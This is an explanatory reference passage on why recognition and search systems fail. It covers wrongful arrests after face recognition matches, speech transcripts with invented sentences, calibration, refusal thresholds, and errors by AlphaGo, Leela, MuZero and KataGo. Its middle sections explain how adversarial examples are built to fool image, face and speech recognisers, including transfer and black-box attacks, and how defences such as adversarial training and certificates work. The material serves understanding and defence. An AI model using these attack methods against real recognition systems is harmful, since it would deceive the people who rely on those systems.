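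Both sets of figures come from the authorities that ran the trials. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objects that the error rates of police systems remain uncertain because there is too little audited field data.

### The arrest of Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store parking lot. After learning it was stolen, he reported the crime. Investigators at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a surveillance image of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports the case.

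Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police arrested him anyway. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson said he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The figure of 85 percent sounds like a probability that Richardson was the seller, but similarity scores are not probabilities.

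Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that the police showed to the witness and his brother. A line-up normally tests a suspicion that came from somewhere else, such as a fingerprint or a tip. An innocent suspect would then resemble the culprit only by chance, and the witness may well pick nobody. Face recognition removes this protection because the software selects the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. The police then add photographs of people known to be innocent, chosen for their resemblance to the suspect. The suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, whether or not he is guilty. If the witness picks him, the choice may reflect only the resemblance that the software already found.

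The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this argument in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2023 over an attempt to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An investigator from the same sheriff's office had run the search. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, and they used the match as key evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

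The ACLU has identified at least 15 people, including Richardson and Dillon, whom American police have arrested since 2019 after false matches.

Police forces defend face recognition as a source of leads. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called it one tool among many and denied that it had been the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Discussing Dillon's case, Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would throw out any officer who offered a match as the sole grounds for an arrest. In Western Australia, officers had to check each alert and could not arrest someone on an alert alone. There is a reasonable case for this use, since a lead does little harm to an innocent person if the police check it properly, and a gallery of millions is far too large for people to search by eye. In Richardson's case, checking where he had been at the time would have been enough to clear him.

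Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, over a face recognition match. Kilmer's department allows such matches to be used only as leads. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss the suit and found that Kilmer did not have immunity at this stage. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

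The fifteen arrests show that human review can fail even when strong evidence of innocence is available. They can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches police ran over the same years. The count is also a minimum, since it leaves out anyone who never learned that software had picked them out or who could not prove an alibi. It excludes misses too, because they leave no innocent person to report them.

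### Uneven errors and invented sentences in speech

Speech recognition has had similar gaps between groups. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases spoken by both groups, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with the sound of the speech, probably because their training data included too few recordings of Black speakers.

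Those five systems are now several generations old. Newer ones, trained on far more varied recordings, make a different kind of error. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1 percent of the transcripts Whisper produced in 2023 contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38 percent of these made-up passages were harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about a person. They appeared in 1.7 percent of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, and in 1.2 percent of recordings of other speakers. Long pauses seem to be part of the reason, because the decoder then has little sound to transcribe and continues with likely text.

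Invented words like these barely raise the word error rate. If one transcript in 100 gains ten of them and the average transcript has 20 words, the rate rises by only half a percentage point.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) traced much of the problem to three of the decoder's 20 attention heads. When the researchers switched off the heads one at a time, they found that these three accounted for more than 75 percent of the text that a later version of Whisper invented for recordings of city noise. Retraining the three heads on recordings without speech cut the invented text by over 80 percent and hardly changed the accuracy on real speech. This is encouraging, but noise without any speech is an easier case than a speaker who pauses mid-sentence.

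### Why good test results do not carry over

Distribution shift can reduce accuracy even when the new inputs look much like the old ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image recognisers. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, yet the recognisers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The recognisers that did best on the old test also did best on the new one, so they hadn't simply been tuned to the old test. When the researchers kept only the pictures whose labels annotators agreed on most, accuracy returned to about its old level. A slight difference in how people select photographs can affect accuracy more than several years of progress in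 network design.

Recognition systems also fail because networks learn shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't define it. A network can learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on, and an ordinary test will not reveal this if the cows in the test images also stand on grass.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) separated two such features in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They altered pictures so that the shape belonged to one kind of object and the surface to another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22 percent of the time, although it did well on ordinary photographs. The researchers then retrained the network on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings,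 which made texture useless as a clue, and its share of shape choices rose to 81 percent.

The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data. It is also weaker in some later networks. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that one of Google's largest image networks chose the shape 87 percent of the time. But researchers have to find a shortcut before they can remove it, and texture was easy to test because they already suspected it.

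### Confidence that is too high

A system that fails on unfamiliar inputs would be less dangerous if its confidence also fell. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured how well confidence tracks accuracy. One network in the study, which sorted small pictures into 100 categories, had an expected calibration error of 16.5 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. A much older and smaller design made more mistakes but was better calibrated.

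They found a simple remedy called temperature scaling. A network gives each possible answer *i* a raw score *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*j*</sub> / *T*).

Normally the temperature *T* is 1. With two possible answers whose scores are 3 and 1, the first gets a probability of 88 percent. Raising *T* to 2 lowers this to 73 percent. The order of the answers stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before but gives its top answer a lower probability. Guo and colleagues chose the value of *T* that best fitted a separate set of labelled pictures, which reduced the calibration error to 1.3 points.

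The correction holds only for inputs like the ones used to choose *T*. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues blurred and distorted test pictures by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell faster than confidence, and temperature scaling gave less protection as the distortion increased. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer designs are better calibrated from the start, though their calibration also gets worse as the inputs become less familiar.

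### What refusing to answer can catch

A recognition system can withhold its answer when its confidence is below a set limit. Its coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. The example system at the start of this reference gave 600 answers at 95 percent confidence, of which 90 percent were right, and 400 at 60 percent confidence, of which 65 percent were right. If it withholds every answer below 90 percent confidence, its coverage is 60 percent and its error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. This removes 140 wrong answers and 260 right ones. The other 60 wrong answers remain, each with a stated confidence of 95 percent.

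In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let a network refuse to classify some ImageNet pictures. The network made five guesses per picture and was counted wrong only if all five were wrong. Refusing about 40 percent of the pictures guaranteed, with 99.9 percent probability, an error rate of at most 2 percent on the rest. The guarantee assumes that later pictures come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the refusal threshold.

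Refusal works well for low-confidence mistakes, such as a blurred face with a middling score. It cannot catch high-confidence mistakes, which include several of the face recognition errors described above. An identical twin can score as high as the right person, and so can a stranger from a group whose false match rate is high at the chosen threshold, even in a perfect photograph. A separate check can reject Grother's 32 by 24 pixel face for its size, but the similarity score does not reveal the problem.

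Refusing to answer when confidence is low can also help some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that raising the confidence threshold often increased average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. Raising it sometimes even lowered a group's accuracy, because the network assigned higher confidence to its mistakes on that group than to its correct answers.

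The refused cases usually go to a person, who may not do much better. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

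## Why can small changes fool a recognition system?

A recognition system can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Blur and bad lighting cause errors by accident, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, so these attacks test a system's worst-case performance.

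In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and had a program look for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The program succeeded with every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, labelled a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches after they had been changed in this way.

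The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. For handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still recognised half of them.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a very simple recogniser, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker can raise every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then pushes the score upwards, by a total of

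ε · *m* · *n*,

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10. If the score is the log odds of "cat", that could take the probability of a cat from 0.7 to 99.3 percent.

Random changes of the same size nearly cancel, because about half raise the score and half lower it. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is only 0.01 × 0.01 × √100,000, or about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 inputs.

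Goodfellow and colleagues altered the images given to a simple recogniser that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent, although people could still read the digits easily. A deeper network got 89.4 percent of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers would have caught few of these mistakes.

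Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly near any given picture because engineers build them from parts that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from a picture to its altered version crossed many linear pieces of the network, so the claim is wrong as stated. Small effects can still add up in a nonlinear function, but this doesn't explain why training produces such sensitive networks.

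### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes can fool a network because training rewards it for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one people cannot see. Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of 0.2 in favour of the right label, and an invisible change can shift it by 0.5. The pattern helps with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can turn it into evidence of strength 0.3 for the wrong label. A visible feature with a strength of 1 would still favour the right label after the same shift.

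To test the idea, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture imperceptibly so that a standard network mistook it for a particular wrong category, which was the same for every picture in a given original category. They then labelled each picture with that wrong category, so to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled.

A new network trained on pictures with invisible changes and wrong labels classified 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for normal training and 10 percent for guessing. Learning from visible features would have lowered its accuracy, because those features were paired with the wrong labels. The network must therefore have learned from the invisible changes, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs.

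When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3 percent. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that part of this accuracy could come from faint traces of visible features that the attack adds. The version with fixed wrong labels avoids this problem, so its lower figure is better evidence.

The main reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), describes changes designed to fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time, but a newly trained network made the intended mistake in only 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these changes, a network trained on the altered images got 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7 percent for the standard attack. So some adversarial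 examples contain no useful pattern and only exploit the quirks of one network.

Nakkiran also showed that small changes can fool a network even in a trivial task. The network learned to tell almost black pictures from almost white ones, but 10 percent of its training labels were wrong. After it memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could fool it, although a simple rule would have withstood changes 90 times as large.

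In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful patterns. They argued that removing a network's quirks would still leave the examples that come from useful patterns. Nakkiran's result supports them in one respect, because the changes that taught a new network nothing also failed to fool a new network.

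The usefulness of the invisible patterns depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained only such patterns. On one collection of pictures, a network trained with labels kept 64.5 percent of its normal accuracy, while one that learned by matching altered copies of the same picture kept 7.4 percent. The patterns look more like another shortcut, similar to recognising cows by the grass, than like properties of cats and dogs.

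A newer explanation is that the features a network stores overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of a small ImageNet network, whose features have to overlap because it must distinguish 1,000 categories using 512 numbers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments suggesting that this overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples. This explanation is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two by explaining that a network that learns to ignore fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so they overlap less. Elimadi still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open problem.

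### What an attacker needs

Attacks are easiest with full access to the network. Training calculates how each parameter affects the error, and the same calculation can show how each pixel affects it. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the scores can use trial and error. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that this is often enough to break a defence, although attacks with full access usually work better.

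An attacker can sometimes fool a network without access to it by making adversarial examples on their own network, because such examples often work on other networks too. Szegedy and colleagues found that altered digits made for one network gave another an error rate of 20.3 percent, while larger random noise caused no errors. Networks also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar patterns.

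Similar attacks work on face and speech recognition. A change to a photograph can push the similarity score for two strangers above the threshold for a match, or push the score for two photographs of the same person below it. A change to a recording can alter the transcript while a listener notices little or nothing. Some altered images still work after someone prints them and photographs the print, and some altered recordings still work when a loudspeaker plays them to a microphone. These attacks are harder because the change has to survive differences in lighting, angle and background noise.

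### Training on the attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

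Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and E the average over the training data. *S* is the set of permitted changes δ, typically those that shift no colour value by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. The attack then starts again on the adjusted network.

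Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise instead left the rate between 86 and 91 percent, as would be expected if random changes tend to cancel out. But a typical attack takes ten steps per picture, so each round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

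No program can find the exact small change that most increases a large network's error, so training approximates it. A network may therefore resist the attack used in training but not a better one. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences that later proved ineffective. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, therefore tests every entry with the same combination of four attacks, called AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, an undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.78 percent to zero. In the 2020 ranking, four networks with proposed defences also scored below 2 percent.

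Defences have improved since then, but they still reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The figures in the table come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), except those for the robust ImageNet network, which come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

| Test and largest permitted change | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures | Leading robust network, unaltered pictures | Same robust network, attacked pictures |
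|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps of 255 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The robust networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and their ImageNet figures come from a sample of 1,000 pictures. Part of the accuracy gap on unaltered pictures is because the best ordinary networks have better designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet networks of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on these pictures by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

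### When people are fooled too

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that more data and bigger networks would raise accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to only about 90 percent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

In a small test in the same study, people also scored about 90 percent on these pictures. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. A network that still gave the original label would count as correct, so a perfect score is not a sensible goal. These attacks targeted a robust network, which errs only when the changes are larger or more meaningful. Pictures made to fool ordinary networks fool people only when they have very little time to look.

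Reznik and colleagues found large differences between how robust networks and people classify pictures. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50 percent, because a person who agreed with one network disagreed with the other, but the results do show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the rest.

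A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training offers no proof that a better attack will fail, but certified defences do, for changes up to a given size. A common method, random smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the original picture only slightly alters which noisy copies are likely, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

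Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of change that the answer is guaranteed to survive as

*r* = (σ / 2) (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*<sub>1</sub> is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the votes, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90 and 10 percent, *r* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The estimates come from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

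The radius *r* limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changed all 150,528 numbers in a colour picture equally, a radius of 0.64 would allow each to change by less than half a brightness step. The guarantee also does not cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the picture.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make a system secure. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly, but not that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the wrong answer can receive a certificate too. Even a program that called every picture a cat would have all its answers certified. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them how much they need to change a picture, so Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted users see them.

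### Why there is no second look

A face recogniser normally produces its embedding in a single forward pass. If a small change to the picture moves the embedding towards the wrong person's, the rest of the program still just compares it with the gallery. Running the network again on the same picture would give the same embedding.

A search program can sometimes recover from this kind of error because it also runs its network on the positions that follow a move, and their values may contradict the first estimate. Attacks on Go programs have shown that search is not complete protection. A system recognizing a face in a photograph has no following positions to examine. Randomized smoothing runs the same network on many noisy copies of the photograph, but every copy still contains the attacker's change. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) explores extra computation at answer time as a defence for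 models that handle both pictures and text.

A second check is more useful if it uses different information. A border gate could take another photograph from a different angle, and a change designed for the first camera might not work on it. An officer could also compare the traveller with the passport. Changes that fool an ordinary network rarely fool a person with time to look, although passport officers also make many mistakes.

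## When do search systems fail without anyone trying to beat them?

In ordinary use, a search system can't correct a bad first estimate if it never tries the right move, stops before the consequences appear, or misjudges later positions in the same way as the first one. It can also fail if its model of what its actions do is wrong.

### The move that AlphaGo's search ignored

AlphaGo won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and seemed to be winning the fourth when Lee, on move 78, wedged a white stone into the middle of the board. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably comes from the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves.

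In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the search would run about nine million simulations before first visiting a move with a probability of 0.0001. AlphaGo's settings were different, but it probably examined Lee's move very little before he played it.

That explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why it answered it badly, since every later search started from a position that included the stone. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70 percent chance of winning. The estimate collapsed only on move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo then played very bad moves until move 101, and it resigned after move 180. It had learned to maximise its chance of winning rather than its score, so once every move seemed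 to lose, it probably had little basis for choosing between them.

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, suggested in a talk that June that the right answer to move 78 may have been too deep in the search tree, or that the value network may have trained on too few similar positions. According to notes on the talk in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, the latest version answered the move correctly, apparently because of more training. Fixing that position does not show which others the program would get wrong. The news site beSUCCESS reported that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the game that it was hard to predict where a program that learns from self-play will have gaps in its knowledge.

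### Losses beyond the end of the search

A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may choose moves that only delay a loss. Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and is bound to lose a trapped bishop on the sixth. If it first gives away a pawn with a threat that the opponent has to answer, it loses the bishop on the eighth move instead. Only the loss of the pawn now falls within the six moves it searches, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well. This is called the horizon effect. Chess programs reduce it by following captures and checks further before they score a position.

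Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but it can overlook a short refutation while it explores much longer lines. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied traps, moves that let the opponent force a win. The level of a trap is the number of moves the win takes, counting both players' moves. In 200 grandmaster chess games, about 12 percent of the positions after 47 moves contained a trap of level 5 or lower. Go has few sudden endings like these, because the result depends on territory across the whole board.

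The researchers then let an older form of Monte Carlo tree search, without a neural network, examine as many positions as minimax needed to detect a trap. On one board with a level-5 trap, the search valued its highest-rated move at −0.056 and the losing move at −0.066, although the losing move's true value was −1. They also started the search from the position after the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It identified a level-3 trap, but its values for traps at levels 5 and 7 usually stayed above −0.15. With the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70 percent of its time on positions more than five moves deep, beyond the point where the game should have ended.

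Ramanujan and colleagues saw this as a major reason why minimax programs were much better at chess at the time, while Monte Carlo programs were better at Go. Neural networks have since made Monte Carlo search very strong at chess, partly because a good policy directs the search towards refutations. But it can still fall into traps. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a position from a master game in which Leela Chess Zero recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent. After the move, which let White force checkmate, Leela's estimate fell to zero.

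### Errors that a whole branch shares

Searching deeper does not help if the program misjudges every position it reaches. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero's chess, includes test positions based on a puzzle named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. In the original, Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, while White has only a king and four pawns. By the usual count of material, Black leads 33 points to 4, but the position is a draw.

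Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns. Black's three bishops all move on dark squares, so White can keep moving the king between light squares, where they can't attack it. White only has to avoid capturing a rook, which would open the wall. Chess players call a defence like this a fortress.

A program that relies heavily on material will rate the Penrose position as winning for Black. Black's bishop moves don't change the material, so the program gives much the same wrong score to the positions that follow. The rules declare a draw after each player has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but that draw is 100 moves deep in the search tree. One variant in the set adds a fourth bishop, which makes the material count even more misleading. A comment on another variant suggests that stalemates may be easier for programs to handle than fortresses, which would make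 sense because a stalemate ends the game and a search can reach it.

Statistics gives a limit on what averaging can achieve. Suppose a search averages *n* estimates of a move's value. Each has an error with variance *s*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the average's error:

*s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

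If *s* is 0.3 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error from 0.3 to 0.03. If their correlation is 0.25, the typical error is 0.152 after 100 estimates and 0.150 after 10,000, and searching longer can't reduce it further. In a fortress, the correlation is close to 1, so averaging barely reduces the error.

A search can choose the wrong move when the network makes the same error throughout the branch that follows one move, but not in the other branches. A longer search can correct such an error only by reaching positions that the network judges more accurately, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. An error that raises every move's score equally doesn't affect the choice.

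### When choosing the highest score makes things worse

Independent errors cause a different problem. Suppose a program scores several equally good moves, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring move is the one with the most favourable error. On average, its score is too high by about 1.5 if there are 10 moves, and by about 2.5 if there are 100. The same thing can happen when a learned grader picks the best of many answers from a language model.

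Monte Carlo tree search partly corrects for a move whose average score is high by luck, because it keeps returning to the move with the highest score. New estimates tend to bring that average down, unless they repeat the original error.

Minimax can make independent errors worse. Suppose a program misjudges one position in ten and faces a lost position, where all 20 legal moves lose. If it judges the position directly, it has a 90 percent chance of recognising the loss. If it looks one move ahead, it must judge all 20 resulting positions correctly, and the chance of that is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. Looking ahead has the opposite effect in a position with several winning moves, because the program would have to misjudge all of them to miss the win.

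Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions in some games. This effect, known as search pathology, appears when the values of neighbouring positions are largely unrelated. Monte Carlo tree search can have the same problem in some artificial games.

Searching deeper rarely leads to worse moves in chess, where a good position usually leads to other good ones and an advantage often becomes easier to recognise as play continues. Sudden endings also help, because a deeper search reaches more positions whose result is certain. The traps that cause problems for Monte Carlo search are therefore one reason depth helps minimax. In Braun's measurements, chess ratings rose with every increase in search.

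### When the model is wrong

Because MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, even a thorough search can rest on false predictions.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the model predicted with the real ones. For a sequence of *h* actions, the error is

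| Σ<sub>*k*</sub> γ<sup>*k*</sup> *r*<sub>*k*</sub> − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> γ<sup>*k*</sup> *u*<sub>*k*</sub> |,

where *k* runs from 0 to *h* − 1, *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the real reward at step *k*, *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is the predicted reward, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For example, if the real rewards are 1, 1 and 1, the model predicts 1, 1 and 0, and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.81.

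The model's predictions got worse as the behaviour tested moved further from the behaviour that had produced the training data. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find something better than what the system already does. A search that picks the highest predicted reward may also choose actions that the model overrates.

He and colleagues found that the policy reduces this problem by steering the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. The same mechanism probably kept AlphaGo's search away from Lee's move 78. Ignoring improbable moves saves time but risks missing a good one. When the search uses a learned model instead of exact rules, ignoring them also avoids some of the model's worst predictions.

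MuZero did much better with planning than with its policy alone throughout training. The search also uses the value network, which may account for part of the gain, so the gain does not show that the model was accurate. He et al. cite another study in which planning during play added little in most tasks once training was over, possibly because the policy was already about as good as it could be.

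### Comparing programs with perfect play

Researchers have solved chess for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and published the results in databases called tablebases. These make it possible to identify individual mistaken moves, even by programs that no human can beat.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They used every position in which the player could throw away a win or a draw, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did so, which means a slow win was still correct. The stronger of two networks made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames with 400 simulations. The table adds up their counts for the six four-piece types, which contain about 20.6 million positions.

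| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

Search removed 98.5 percent of the strong network's mistakes, leaving mistakes in about one of every 29,000 positions. The weak network made more mistakes with search than the strong one did without it. In the queen against rook endgame, which Haque and colleagues studied in more detail, search corrected every mistake in positions near checkmate, and the remaining mistakes were all in positions farther from it.

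Search occasionally replaced Leela's correct first choice with a wrong one. In one position, a pawn move to d4 won and a king move to b3 only drew. The policy rated the pawn move slightly higher, by 0.356 to 0.348, but the value output rated the king move higher, by 0.146 to 0.105. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela chose the king move. At about 2,200, the search tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onwards Leela chose the pawn move. In another position, it needed about 12,000 simulations to find the right move. A short search can therefore be worse than none when the value output is wrong, although longer searches found the right move in the chess examples the researchers followed.

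Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared newer versions of both programs on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47 percent of winning positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Leela. Searching up to 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets where the researchers tried it, and Leela still made fewer. This is weak evidence about Stockfish in normal use, because the program is built to examine millions of positions a second, not 400, and the researchers ran it at a setting of 2850 Elo, below its full strength.

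A more recent test found larger gaps in Go. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that another program could solve exactly. In 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, White wins by half a point with perfect play, so the smallest error can lose the game. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58 percent of the time without search and 74 percent of the time with 100 visits. When the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of visits, up to 102,400, KataGo's success rate rose at first and then fell.

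In a modified version of one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in longer searches. Its estimated chances of winning had stayed high for several losing moves, so extra visits could not separate good moves from bad. In another puzzle, it rated every move below 40 percent, including the one that won. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to a losing move. In both puzzles, the network seems to have made the same error throughout a branch of the search. It seems not to have learned the relative value of some small endgame moves, and it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

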